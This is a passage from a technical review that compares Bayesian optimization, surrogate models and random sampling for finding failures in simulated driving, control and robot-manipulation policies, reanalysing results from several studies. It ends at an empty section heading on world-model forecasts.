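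The same margin caused problems with six parameters, even with Thompson sampling. One of the ten runs took 472 simulations to find a scenario with no valid plan. Random sampling would take that long about once in 40 million searches. Awasthi and colleagues fixed the problem by training the GP alternately on the displacement and on whether the planner had found a plan. This lowered both the average number of simulations and the variation between runs.

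The paper describes the six-parameter result as two orders of magnitude more efficient than the grid. By the same measure, random sampling would be about 700 times as efficient as the grid. A full grid is useful for mapping failures, but it is a poor baseline for search because it keeps running long after it finds the first one.

The extra parameters also raised the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 4.2% to 31%, because the planner does not account for side wind or icy roads. The starting position in the lane hardly mattered, so including it gave the surrogate another dimension to model but did not affect random sampling.

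### Mapping the failures

In Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the aim is to divide the whole scenario space into regions where the policy passes, regions where it fails and regions where the outcome is uncertain. Their method, GUARD, fits a GP to the smallest distance between the car and any other road user. A run fails if that distance is below 1 metre. After 200 simulations chosen only for their uncertainty, GUARD runs the scenario with the highest value of

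$$\beta\,\sigma(x) - \lvert \mu(x) - 1 \rvert$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the GP's predicted distance in metres and its uncertainty. This rule favours scenarios near the boundary between passing and failing. Suppose one candidate has a predicted distance of 1.1 metres with an uncertainty of 0.2, and another has 0.2 metres with an uncertainty of 0.3. With $\beta = 2$ the scores are 0.3 and −0.2, so GUARD runs the first, although it has only a 31% chance of failing and the second is almost certain to fail. A falsifier would choose the second, but its result would add little to the map.

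Tu and colleagues, all at the self-driving company Waabi, tested a motion planner in ten scenarios with five parameters each. Every method had 1,000 simulations and five trials per scenario. The grid method used four values per parameter and assumed that every combination of values in a cell had the same outcome as the one tested there.

| Measure | Grid | GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all failures correctly marked as failures | 25.0% | 58.9% |
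| Share of the supposedly safe region that actually fails | 18.9% | 5.9% |
| Share of the space with a definite prediction | 87.7% | 94.3% |

GUARD also beat four other methods, including two that choose tests adaptively but divide the space into cells. However, its gain over the grid combines the effects of adaptive testing and of using a GP to interpolate between tests, which would improve the map even if the tests were random. Separating the two effects would require fitting the same GP to 1,000 random simulations.

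GUARD's lead over grid search grew as the number of parameters rose from one to five. This is partly because a grid of 1,000 tests gets coarser, going from 31 values per parameter with two parameters to four with five. The widening gap therefore doesn't show that GUARD's advantage over random sampling grows too.

The test set-up may also have suited the GP. Tu and colleagues evaluated each scenario space on a fine grid and interpolated linearly between the points, so that they didn't have to run every simulation anew. Interpolation turns any sudden jump in the planner's behaviour into a slope, which is easier for a GP to model.

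The accuracy figures also imply a base failure rate of roughly 20% to 40% of scenarios. The estimate varies with which method's figures are used, because averages over ten scenarios don't combine exactly. At these rates, random sampling would typically find a first failure within five tests. GUARD is therefore evidence that a GP helps to map failures in five dimensions, but it provides little evidence of whether a GP helps to find rare ones.

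### Choosing from recorded traffic

A developer can take scenarios from recorded driving instead of inventing them. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) did this at Waymo with 44,911 short traffic recordings. Their method, BAMS, looks for near-accidents while estimating how often they happen.

A recording has no natural list of scenario parameters, so BAMS computes them from a top-down picture of the scene that shows the road layout and the positions of other road users. One neural network, trained to give similar numbers to pictures from the same recording, turns the picture into 512 numbers. A second network compresses these to 12, which the GP uses as the scenario parameters.

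The margin is calculated from time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if they kept moving as they are. BAMS takes the shortest time to collision in each of a recording's 32 simulated continuations, and the recording's score is the 25th percentile of those values. A recording therefore counts as a near-accident only if about a quarter of its continuations come close enough to a collision, which prevents a single unusual simulation from determining the result.

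If the GP gives a recording a failure probability $q$, its remaining uncertainty is

$$h = q(1-q)$$

This is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. BAMS chooses the simulations expected to most reduce the average of $h$ over all 44,911 recordings. It therefore favours uncertain recordings that resemble many others over ones that are almost certain to fail.

BAMS found ten times as many issues as either random sampling or importance sampling, which draws more often from scenarios expected to be dangerous. The variance of BAMS's estimated failure rate was one-fifteenth that of random sampling, which would need 15 times as many simulations to match it.

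A tenfold gain is surprising for a GP with 12 parameters and only tens of simulations. Similar traffic situations recur, so most recordings probably have close neighbours, and one result can inform the predictions for many of them. If the recordings were spread evenly through a 12-dimensional cube, one result would be almost no help in predicting the others. The search also can't move to the corners of the space, because it can choose only scenarios that have occurred.

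The gain may not be due to the GP alone. BAMS can also use simulators that need less compute, such as ones in which other road users don't react to the car, and it chooses the simulation that removes the most uncertainty per unit of compute. The $1/p$ ceiling still applies to the number of failures found per full simulation, so if the tenfold gain was measured that way, at most 10% of the recordings were failures. Here $p$ is the failure rate in recorded traffic, where dangerous scenes are presumably rarer than in a parameter range that a tester has chosen to be difficult.

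### Surrogates trained on the policy's own history

An evolutionary search can also use a surrogate to predict which new scenarios are worth simulating. SAMOTA, a 2022 tool for testing driving systems, does this in a search that targets several requirements at once. According to *DreamTest*, it uses three classical surrogates: polynomials, radial basis function networks and Kriging (another name for GP regression).

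*DreamTest*, from October 2026, compares these surrogates with newer ones and includes a random baseline. Two of its tests are driving tasks with 24 scenario parameters each. In Parking, the policy must reach a given slot without hitting parked cars. The parameters describe the target slot, the car's starting position and which other slots are occupied. In DonkeyCar, the policy steers a small car from camera images, and the parameters describe 12 successive pieces of track. Both policies were trained with reinforcement learning.

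The developers of a policy trained in simulation already have thousands of simulations from its training. The Parking log has 5,099 episodes and the DonkeyCar log 5,779, each with its scenario and outcome. A surrogate can learn from these episodes without using any of the test budget, so it needs no warm-up. However, the logged outcomes come from earlier, less trained versions of the policy. When the researchers reran the Parking scenarios with the final policy, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. In DonkeyCar it rose from 11.5% to 12.8%, and one outcome in ten changed.

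Most surrogates use only the scenario and the outcome from each episode. The new one also learns from every step in between. It is a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode unfolds. From the scenario parameters it generates a starting state, then repeatedly predicts the policy's next action and the state that follows. At each step $t$ it also predicts the probability $e_t$ that the episode ends there and the probability $f_t$ that such an ending is a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

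$$\sum_t S_{t-1}\, e_t\, f_t$$

where $S_{t-1}$ is the probability that the episode is still running after the previous step. For example, if the car has a 70% chance of stopping at a sharp bend, where the predicted failure probability is 0.9, and otherwise reaches the end of the track, where it is 0.1, the score is $0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66$. The surrogate averages this over several imagined episodes.

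The world model's imagined episodes aren't very accurate. After 30 steps in DonkeyCar, the error in the imagined car's observations was 0.55 standard deviations, barely better than the 0.60 from always predicting the average trajectory. But they don't have to be accurate to rank scenarios. The researchers scored the rankings on a scale where a random order gets the base failure rate and a perfect order gets 1. Against the logged DonkeyCar outcomes, the world model scored 0.39, while a classifier that used the same trained network without imagining the episode scored 0.18.

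Each method then proposed 50 scenarios for simulation, and the researchers repeated this ten times. They counted only new failures, meaning those whose parameters didn't match a failure in the log after rounding to four decimal places. The table shows each surrogate's best result among the search algorithms tried, with either one model or an average of ten:

| Method | New failures, Parking | New failures, DonkeyCar |
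|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.5 | at most 0.7 |
| Gaussian process | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Neural classifier | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| World model | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In Parking, the GP found only a few more failures than random sampling, even after training on up to 3,000 logged episodes. This is consistent with the difficulty GPs have with 24 parameters. The neural classifier did far better, helped by a genetic algorithm that started from the logged failures.

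MDPFuzz, a falsifier that uses neither a surrogate nor the log, found 0.5 new failures in Parking, and a simpler version found 0.7. Neither did better than random sampling, because the base failure rate is only 1.4%. At that rate, 50 tests have about an even chance of including a failure, so in about half the runs the falsifier would use up its budget without finding a failure to build on.

The world model's gain on Parking is 29, but the random baseline comes from only about five failures in 500 simulations. With slightly different luck, the gain could have been 15 or 60. At the final policy's failure rate of 1.4%, random sampling should find an average of 0.7 failures in 50 tests, which would give a gain of 21.

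The DonkeyCar baseline is harder to explain because random sampling found at most 0.7 failures in 50 tests, when about 6.4 would be expected at a failure rate of 12.8%. Chance can't produce a difference that large over ten runs, so the random sampler was probably drawing easier tracks than those in the log. If it had drawn tracks like the logged ones, the world model's gain would have been about 2 instead of 17 or more, and the GP would have had almost no gain.

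The choice of search algorithm also affected the results. In DonkeyCar, the world model did best when it ranked 3,000 fresh tracks and proposed the highest-scoring ones. When it guided a genetic algorithm that started from logged failures, an average of 33 of its 50 proposals exactly repeated those failures. An average of only 3.8 were new failures, and nearly all of these showed the same kind of behaviour.

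*DreamTest* compares methods by number of simulations, not by time. Training one DonkeyCar world model takes about an hour, so training ten in sequence takes about ten hours. A run of 50 simulations takes under half an hour. In ten hours, random sampling could therefore run about 1,100 simulations and find up to 15 failures, slightly more than the 12.2 from one run with the world models. The training is worth the time if the developer reuses the models for several runs, trains them in parallel or has a slower simulator.

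Other work from 2026 continues both lines of research but leaves out random sampling. *SimFusion* compares evolutionary search with and without a surrogate, given equal time. In an emergency-braking scenario, the surrogate more than doubled the failures found, from 76 to 164, but they covered only 11% of the known kinds of failure, against 60% without it. In a scenario where another car cuts in, the search found 88 failures with the surrogate and 129 without it. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacking car trained by reinforcement learning with the VerifAI toolkit's cross-entropy sampler, which moves its sampling towards the parameter values that did best in earlier tests. The sampler found more failures in a single-lane platoon, and the trained attacker found more on a multi-lane highway.

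### Gain over random sampling

The next table puts the results side by side. For Awasthi and colleagues, the random baseline is the one calculated from their grid.

| Study | Parameters | Base failure rate | Surrogate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, highway | 3 | 3.9% and 4.2% | GP | None shown |
| Awasthi and colleagues, highway with wind and ice | 6 | 3.6% and 31% | GP | None shown |
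| Tu and colleagues, ten scenarios | 5 | Roughly 20–40% | GP | 2.4 times the failures mapped, compared with a grid |
| Sinha and colleagues, recorded traffic | 12 | Probably 10% or less | GP, with cheaper simulators | 10 times the issues |
| *DreamTest*, Parking | 24 | 1.4% | GP | 5.6 times the new failures |
| *DreamTest*, Parking | 24 | 1.4% | World model | 29 times the new failures |
| *DreamTest*, DonkeyCar | 24 | 12.8% on logged tracks, at most 1.4% in random tests | GP | At least 9.6 times, or about 1 at the 12.8% rate |
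| *DreamTest*, DonkeyCar | 24 | 12.8% on logged tracks, at most 1.4% in random tests | World model | At least 17 times, or about 2 at the 12.8% rate |

If anything, the gain grows as parameters are added, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a GP that starts with no data. Differences in the base failure rate explain part of this, since the gain can reach 71 when the rate is 1.4% but only about 3 when it is 31%.

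Prior data probably explains much of the rest. The surrogates with 24 parameters were trained on thousands of episodes before the test began, and the one with 12 had tens of thousands of real traffic scenes available. The GPs of Awasthi and colleagues had 15 or 30 warm-up simulations. The studies with rarer failures also had more prior information, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes.

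The Parking results are the most useful for comparing surrogates, because the policy, the parameters, the training log and the budget stay the same. They are good evidence that with 24 parameters and a long training log, a neural surrogate finds more failures than a GP. However, every surrogate trained only on the log and proposed all its scenarios without new simulation results, so the experiment doesn't test BO in its usual form, which updates the GP after each simulation and uses it to choose the next.

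None of these driving studies compares BO with random sampling on the same budget in the case where BO should do best: a handful of parameters, a smooth margin and a policy that fails in fewer than 1% of scenarios. The low-dimensional studies used policies that fail too often for a surrogate to save many tests.

The size of the gains isn't comparable between studies either, because the studies set different tasks (finding a first failure, mapping a failure region or collecting new failures) and use different baselines (a grid, a traffic log or a random track generator). Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026) make a related complaint in *Drivora*, that search-based driving tests use different scenario spaces, simulators and driving systems and so take considerable effort to reuse. They offer a common scenario format for the open-source simulator CARLA, with a search engine based on evolutionary methods.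 A tester could use Drivora to run BO and random sampling on the same scenarios, but would first have to add BO.

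## Experiments on navigation and learned control

Elimelech and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization, a genetic algorithm and random sampling on a simulated car with three obstacles, running 20 searches with each method. The experiment has six scenario parameters and a base failure rate of about 0.5%. This is close to the case that the driving studies leave out, except that the margin isn't smooth.

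### The car and its three obstacles

Elimelech and colleagues also tested five versions of their own method, which builds a tree of scenarios. It starts from a random scenario, then repeatedly picks one already in the tree, moves one or more of its obstacles and simulates the result. Because the laser has a short range, moving an obstacle doesn't affect the car until the car gets near the obstacle's old or new position. The new simulation can start from that moment and reuse the earlier simulation up to that point.

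| Method | Scenarios tested before the first crash | Policy queries | Queries per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 | 64 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 | 52 |
| BO | 123 | 7,901 | 64 |
| Tree, new obstacle positions drawn at random | 135 | 7,192 | 53 |
| Tree, obstacles moved by random shifts | 134 | 6,537 | 49 |
| Tree, always extends the nearest miss | 116 | 5,503 | 48 |
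| Tree, extends the nearest miss 80% of the time and explores otherwise | 96 | 4,703 | 49 |
| The same, but exploration also compares the car's paths | 89 | 4,524 | 51 |

Bayesian optimization needed about a third fewer tests than random sampling, but with 20 searches per method, this is weak evidence. If its searches vary in length as much as random ones do, chance alone would produce a gap this large in its favour about 11% of the time.

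The first tree in the table shows how noisy the test counts are. It uses no margins and draws new obstacle positions uniformly, so each scenario, taken alone, is uniformly random. Because its scenarios also share obstacles with earlier ones that passed, it should need at least as many tests on average as random sampling. It needed 135, which suggests that random sampling's 182 is too high, the tree's 135 is too low, or both. If random sampling needs about 158 tests on average, halfway between the two, BO saved 22% of them instead of 32%.

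This tree used about 40% fewer policy queries, which Elimelech and colleagues attribute to the partial simulations. But the queries per scenario fell by only 16%. The rest of the reduction came from the smaller number of scenarios, which was probably luck.

The evidence for the best tree is stronger. It needed 89 tests, fewer than half as many as random sampling. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, although picking the best of five versions makes such a gap more likely. A perfectly even sampler that ignored margins could do about as well, since its limit for this car is 91 tests.

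The BO falsifier searched in the track-based obstacle coordinates, which gave it some expert help. If the random baseline placed obstacles evenly on the map, some of BO's gain could come from the coordinates rather than its search method. A second random baseline that sampled in BO's coordinates would show whether it does.

The set-up was unfavourable to BO in other ways. It used the default kernel and acquisition function of an open-source package. The GP also treated the obstacles as distinct, although swapping two identical obstacles leaves the scene unchanged. Every arrangement of three obstacles therefore appears six times in the parameter space, and a crash in one copy barely changes the GP's predictions for the other five. Numbering the obstacles in order along the track would remove the copies.

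The genetic algorithm used the same margin as BO but did not reduce the number of scenarios tested. Elimelech and colleagues explain that the car crashed only when the obstacles stood in specific arrangements relative to each other. Crossover tends to break up such arrangements, and it produced two of the four scenarios in each generation.

The margin was also a poor guide, because it can jump when a small shift in an obstacle makes the car pass it on the other side. This hurts any method that relies on margins, including BO. But the genetic algorithm keeps only its latest generation, so it can lose its best scenario after one bad round of changes, while the tree keeps every scenario and can return to earlier ones.

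### Control tasks with frequent failures

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022) include a random baseline with an equal budget in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*. They trained neural policies for three small tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and landing a spacecraft. Most of the scenario parameters change the starting state, and the rest change physical properties such as the pole's length. Each method could run 25 to 35 simulations, with 15 random seeds.

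Their acquisition function is entropy search, which chooses the simulation expected to reveal most about where the lowest margin lies. The table gives the average of the worst margins found:

| Task | Parameters | Random sampling | BO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 7 | −0.098 | −0.099 |
| Mountain car | 5 | −0.042 | −0.051 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | −0.291 | −0.551 |

BO also found more failures than random sampling on the mountain car and the lunar lander. Its advantage was largest with four parameters and nearly disappeared with seven, as one would expect from a GP fitted to about 30 simulations. But three tasks with different margins can't establish that trend, and cart-pole may have little room for a worse margin.

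Failures were common in at least one of the tasks. On cart-pole, BO found 20 failures in about 20 simulations, before it could have learned much. This is probably because the parameter ranges allow the cart's position to shift by up to 2 units, while the cart must stay within 1 unit of the centre. These policies are therefore useful for comparing how severe a failure each method finds, but not how quickly it finds one.

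The paper's main subject is a version of BO that also uses a less accurate simulator, assumed to be five times cheaper. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, extended that work to highway driving, merging and roundabouts, with up to nine parameters and 200 simulations per search. They dropped the random baseline and compared standard BO with two variants that also used only the accurate simulator. One was TuRBO, which searches inside a box around its best scenario. The other, πBO, multiplies the acquisition function by the tester's prior belief about where failures lie:

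$$a(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the ordinary acquisition function, $\pi(x)$ is the prior, $n$ is the number of the current simulation and $\beta$ reflects how much the tester trusts the prior. The exponent shrinks as $n$ grows, so the prior matters most at the start. Shahrooei and colleagues used a prior that favours the ends of every parameter range.

TuRBO found the most failures on cart-pole, the highway and the merge, and πBO found the most on the lunar lander. The lander result fits the test set-up, because the lander's starting position can shift sideways by up to 0.5, and the limit in the 2022 paper for how far it may stray from the centre is 0.1. The ends of the starting range are therefore an obvious place to look for failures. A tester who knows this could give random sampling the same prior as πBO, which would make it a fairer baseline.

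Using faster, less accurate simulators reduced the computation needed per confirmed failure in all five tasks, but many of the failures found in them did not occur in the accurate simulator. In the highway task, only about a quarter of the failures reported by the two-simulator version did. In every task except the lunar lander, standard BO on the accurate simulator found more confirmed failures in the same number of simulations.

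Yancosek and Baheri also did not include a random baseline when they tested BEACON, which combines BO with evolutionary search. They compared it with standard BO and CMA-ES on five control systems. Two of these, the mountain car and a device that levitates a magnet, have neural controllers. BEACON and BO ran 150 searches for each of five budgets, from 100 to 500 simulations. CMA-ES had no fixed budget and used between 1,157 and 14,363 simulations on average. The score is the share of simulations that ended in a failure.

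| System | Parameters | BO, 100 simulations | BEACON, 100 | BO, 500 | BEACON, 500 | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 4 | 52% | 75% | 81% | 83% | 87% |
| Automatic transmission | 4 | 53% | 75% | 86% | 75% | 84% |
| Levitating magnet | 8 | 80% | 85% | 75% | 84% | 92% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 5 | 77% | 90% | 81% | 87% | 54% |
| Air-fuel control | 11 | 16% | 15% | 15% | 16% | 17% |

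BEACON's clearest advantage is at 100 simulations, where it beats BO by more than 20 percentage points on the first two systems. On the automatic transmission, BO beats BEACON by 11 percentage points at 500 simulations.

We can estimate a lower bound for the missing random-sampling baseline from BEACON's warm-up. BEACON starts with random simulations, apparently 20 of them, the same number as BO. On the F-16, an average of 89.9 of its first 100 simulations failed. Even if all 80 later simulations failed, about 10 of the 20 random ones must have failed too, so the base failure rate is at least roughly 50%. A falsifier could therefore find at most about twice as many failures as random sampling there, and CMA-ES, at 54%, may have been hardly better than random.

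The F-16, the only aircraft among these systems, has a high failure rate because of its scenarios. The plane starts in a nearly vertical dive at 900 to 4,000 feet, and its automatic system must pull up in time. From 900 feet, at a mid-range speed of 540 feet per second, it has less than two seconds to do so.

In the air-fuel results, three methods all found failures in 15–17% of their simulations, whether they ran 100 or 14,000. A search that learns where the failures are should find them at a higher rate with a larger budget. The simplest explanation is that about 15% of random scenarios fail and none of the methods learned anything useful about the 11 parameters, but only a random baseline could confirm this.

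### Rare failures and weaker policies

The largest gain over random sampling comes from policies that almost never fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a study from DeepMind, tested policies for two tasks. In Driving, a car must follow a race track without hitting a wall, and 12 numbers describe the shape of the track. In Humanoid, a simulated body must stay standing from a given starting pose. They trained five policies per task and counted simulations up to the first failure. The table gives medians over the five policies:

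| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Rerunning scenarios that failed during training | No gain | 10,000 |
| Neural failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Gain of the predictor over random sampling | 198 | 3,100 |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance. Uesato and colleagues measured the baseline failure rate with five million random simulations per policy, enough to produce about 45 failures even at a rate of 1 in 110,000.

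The falsifier draws a pool of random scenarios, 1,000 for Driving and 10,000 for Humanoid, and runs the one with the highest predicted failure probability. If the policy passes, the falsifier draws a new pool. If a random scenario causes a failure with probability $p$, a pool of $n$ contains a failure with probability at most $np$, so choosing the best scenario from the pool can raise the chance of a failure by at most a factor of $n$. The predictor achieved 20% of this maximum gain for Driving and 31% for Humanoid. With pools ten times larger, the falsifier needed a median of 3 tests to find a failure for Driving and 11 for Humanoid.

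Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on episodes from the policy's own training, when weaker versions of it failed much more often. They used the last 150,000 training episodes for Driving and the last 200,000 for Humanoid, and left out the earliest ones, in which the policy failed at nearly everything. A surrogate that started with no data would have had almost no failures to learn from. The Humanoid policies trained for about 300,000 episodes, and a finished policy would fail about three times in that many.

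The predictor's inputs are the scenario $x$ and a description $\theta$ of the policy version, which consists of how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the actions. To explain why old failures are useful, Uesato and colleagues consider an idealized case in which the failure probability splits into two factors:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

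The factor $g$ measures how difficult the scenario is, and $h$ measures how weak the policy is. If an early version of the policy fails 100 times as often as the final one, its episodes contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The estimate of $h$ for the final policy may be badly wrong, but this doesn't affect the search, because the error multiplies every scenario's prediction by the same number and so doesn't change their ranking.

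Real policies don't follow this formula exactly. The method works only if the final policy still has trouble with the kinds of scenario where its weaker versions failed. If late training introduces a new weakness, the predictor has no examples of it.

For Humanoid, the predictor compares a new pose with the 32 most similar ones in the training data. Each neighbour gets a weight $w_i$ that falls with its distance, and the predicted failure probability is

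$$\frac{b + \sum_{\text{failed}} w_i}{2b + \sum_i w_i}$$

where $b$ is a small number that the network learns. If all the neighbours are far away, the weights are near zero and the prediction approaches one half. For a policy that fails once in 110,000 episodes, that is an extremely high prediction, so the falsifier also tries unfamiliar poses. The constant $b$ thus does some of the work that the uncertainty $\sigma$ does in a GP.

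On Humanoid, some of the gain over random sampling did not require a surrogate. Rerunning the scenarios that had failed in training, most recent first, was 11 times as efficient as random sampling. The neural predictor was about 300 times as efficient as rerunning old failures. For one of the five Humanoid policies, none of the old scenarios still caused a failure. On Driving, Uesato and colleagues had trained on harder tracks than they tested on, so fewer than 20 old failures were valid test scenarios, and none of them made the final policy fail.

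The comparison counts only the simulations of the final policy. If it also counted the 200,000 training episodes used for the Humanoid predictor, random sampling would need fewer episodes, at 110,000. Leaving out the training episodes is reasonable because the developer has to train the policy anyway, but an outside tester without the training log can't expect a gain like this.

The predictor's speedup in wall-clock time is smaller, at 27 times on Driving and 61 times on Humanoid. On Driving, random sampling took 2.7 hours on average to find a failure, while the predictor took about 6 minutes, including 5 minutes of training. On Humanoid, random sampling took 77 hours and the predictor took 76 minutes.

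Uesato and colleagues show the value of prior data over random sampling, but they didn't test BO or any other method that uses margins. They argue that classical methods for rare events wouldn't work because those methods need a continuous score and the failure signal in their experiments is binary. But both tasks have an obvious margin that could serve as a score. The humanoid fails when its head drops below 0.7 metres, so one could use its lowest head height, and for the car one could use its smallest distance to a wall. It is unclear whether those margins would lead a search from a typical scenario to a one-in-110,000 failure.

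A falsifier that finds one failure quickly may still miss other kinds. Uesato and colleagues checked this by using the same predictor to estimate the base failure rate. Their estimator draws random scenarios and accepts each with probability $f(x)^{\alpha}$, so it runs more of those that look dangerous. It then corrects for the bias:

$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c_t}{f(x_t)^{\alpha}}$$

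Here $T$ is the number of simulations, $c_t$ is 1 if simulation $t$ failed and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the average of $f(x)^{\alpha}$ over random scenarios. If one scenario was four times as likely to be accepted as another, a failure in it counts a quarter as much. If the predictor gave some real failures a very low probability, they would rarely be sampled but would carry very large weights, so the estimates would vary greatly.

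The estimator needed 750 simulations on Driving and 15,000 on Humanoid to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. Random sampling needed 11,000 and 510,000. The predictor therefore covers the failures reasonably well, but it reduces the number of simulations by factors of only about 14 and 34. An accurate estimate requires that no failing scenario get a very low score, whereas finding one failure requires only that some of them score high. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random sampling in parallel as a safeguard, which at worst doubles the number of simulations.

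### Searching the surrogate harder

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also learn from the training log, but they replace the crude step of picking the best of 1,000 random candidates with a search guided by the predictor. Their tool, Indago, trains a neural classifier on the log, then runs hill climbing or a genetic algorithm on the classifier's output. It simulates only the best scenario from each search.

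The search can start from random scenarios or from ones that failed during training. It can then change a parameter at random or use the classifier's gradient to choose the parameter that most affects the predicted failure probability. For example, if the policy once failed to park next to an occupied space but has since learned to, starting the car facing the other way might make the same scene difficult again.

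Biagiola and Tonella tested policies for parking, track driving and humanoid walking. *DreamTest* later used the first two tasks, and the third has 47 scenario parameters. Each method proposed 100 scenarios in each of ten runs. In the two tasks with a random simulator, they ran every scenario ten times and counted it as a failure only if the policy failed more than half the time. This rule is stricter than that of Uesato and colleagues, who counted a single failure, even one due to chance.

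Indago found 50% more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues, which picks the best candidate from a random pool. Both methods used the same classifier, so the 50% measures the gain from better search, not the gain from adding a surrogate to random sampling. It is modest next to the factors of 198 and 3,100. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made their pools ten times larger, which cut the number of tests by median factors of 1.7 and 2.4. Most of the benefit comes from having a predictor trained on past failures, and searching it more thoroughly adds less.

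In the parking experiments in *DreamTest*, a similar classifier found about 22 times as many new failures as random sampling. This gives a rough idea of the gain, though the policy and training log were different.

The classifiers were inaccurate. On held-out parking episodes, only 24% of the failures they predicted were real, and they missed 83% of the actual failures. For track driving, the figures were 25% and 88%. A falsifier can still use such classifiers because it runs only the highest-scoring scenarios and checks each one in the simulator. If a quarter of those scenarios failed, it would find failures at about 25 times the rate of random sampling on a policy that fails 1% of the time.

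A stronger search could return many copies of one failure, so Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures from all methods into clusters of similar scenarios and measured how many clusters each method reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them. By this measure, Indago's failures were 78% more diverse than those of the random-pool method, and the policy's behaviour in them was 74% more diverse. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on Indago by making scenario diversity a second search goal, alongside predicted failure probability.

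Learning from a training log is difficult when the log contains few failures. To study this, Biagiola and Tonella trained policies in easier versions of the tasks, which left only 17 usable failures for parking and 13 for track driving. They replaced the classifier with a surrogate network that predicts a margin, either how long the car took to park or how far it strayed from the centre of the road. This let it learn from passes as well as failures.

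## Experiments on manipulation policies

Uesato et al. and Biagiola and Tonella had logs of their policies' failures during training, so they could train a surrogate on those logs before testing began. Testers of robot arms often have no such logs. Vision-language-action models are trained mostly on recorded demonstrations, which don't show where the finished model fails, so testers have to use part of their simulation budget to collect training data for the surrogate.

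### Picking up one object

Kanwal and colleagues tested this on four models: OpenVLA, π0, EO-1 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6. A simulated arm had to grasp and lift an object. They chose this task because it is simple and earlier studies found that such models do best on it, which should make failures harder to find. Each scene had four parameters: the object (a can, a bottle, an eggplant, a carrot, an apple, a spoon or a sponge), its two coordinates on the desk and its orientation. Each method generated 200 scenes in each of ten runs.

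The table gives the median share of scenes in which the model failed. On GR00T-N1.6 and EO-1, the best falsifier was the random forest that runs the most distant predicted failure. On the other two models, it was the random forest that weighs failure probability against distance. The ceiling, $1/p$, is the most that any falsifier could gain over random sampling.

| Model | Random sampling | Adaptive random testing | Best falsifier | Gain over random sampling | Ceiling | Passing tests avoided |
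|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 46% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 37% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 43% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 47% |

On GR00T-N1.6, the forest found about 131 failures in 200 scenes, and random sampling found 71. Chance typically shifts the result of a single random run by about 3 percentage points, so it can't explain the 30-point gain over ten runs.

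The gains differ a lot between models, mostly because the largest possible gain differs. The last column gives the share of random sampling's passing tests that the falsifier avoided, which is similar for all four models. OpenVLA passes only about nine of 200 randomly sampled scenes, so avoiding four of them barely changes the failure rate.

Even on GR00T-N1.6, a third of the forest's tests passed. Some of these passes may be unavoidable, because these models can succeed on one run and fail on another in the same scene. If the model failed only 80% of the time on the hardest scene, the ceiling would drop from 2.8 to 2.2.

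Adaptive random testing found failures at a rate only 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than random sampling, a difference that could be due to chance. This is expected in theory, because spreading tests out doesn't raise the average number of failures found. Adding a single decision tree as a surrogate model to adaptive random testing raised the failure rate by 28 points on GR00T-N1.6, 19 on EO-1 and 13 on π0. The surrogate therefore accounts for nearly all the gain, and replacing the tree with a forest adds at most 5 points.

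The forests may have learned little more than which objects are hard to grasp. Suppose a model fails in 80% of scenes with two of the objects and in 18% of scenes with the other five. It would then fail in about 36% of random scenes, as GR00T-N1.6 does. A falsifier that only counted failures per object would soon concentrate on those two objects and approach an 80% failure rate without learning anything about positions.

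The object counts give some support to this explanation. On GR00T-N1.6, the forest that found the most failures made the model fail on 85% of the objects, compared with 96% for random sampling, although both covered about 86% of the desk. The weighted forest reached 97% of the objects and still had a failure rate of 62.8%, so a tester who wants varied failures gives up little by using it. Kanwal and colleagues didn't include a baseline that learns only from the object's identity, which would have shown how much the forest gains from positions and orientations.

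A single tree can also concentrate the search on one region. On EO-1, it raised the failure rate from 36.7% to 56.6%, but its failing runs covered 67.2% of the desk, compared with 70.8% for random sampling.

The paper's abstract reports that GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell from 64.4% to 34.7%. The rate fell because the falsifier changed the mix of scenes, not because the model got worse. Random sampling needs fewer than three tests on average to find a failure, even for the best model, although the abstract describes failures in this kind of testing as sparse. These falsifiers are therefore useful for collecting many failures, perhaps to retrain the model, but not for finding the first. The study shows that a surrogate can learn enough from 200 tests with four parameters, without a training log. It didn't include a GP, so it provides no evidence about BO.

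### Rare errors in a world model's forecasts

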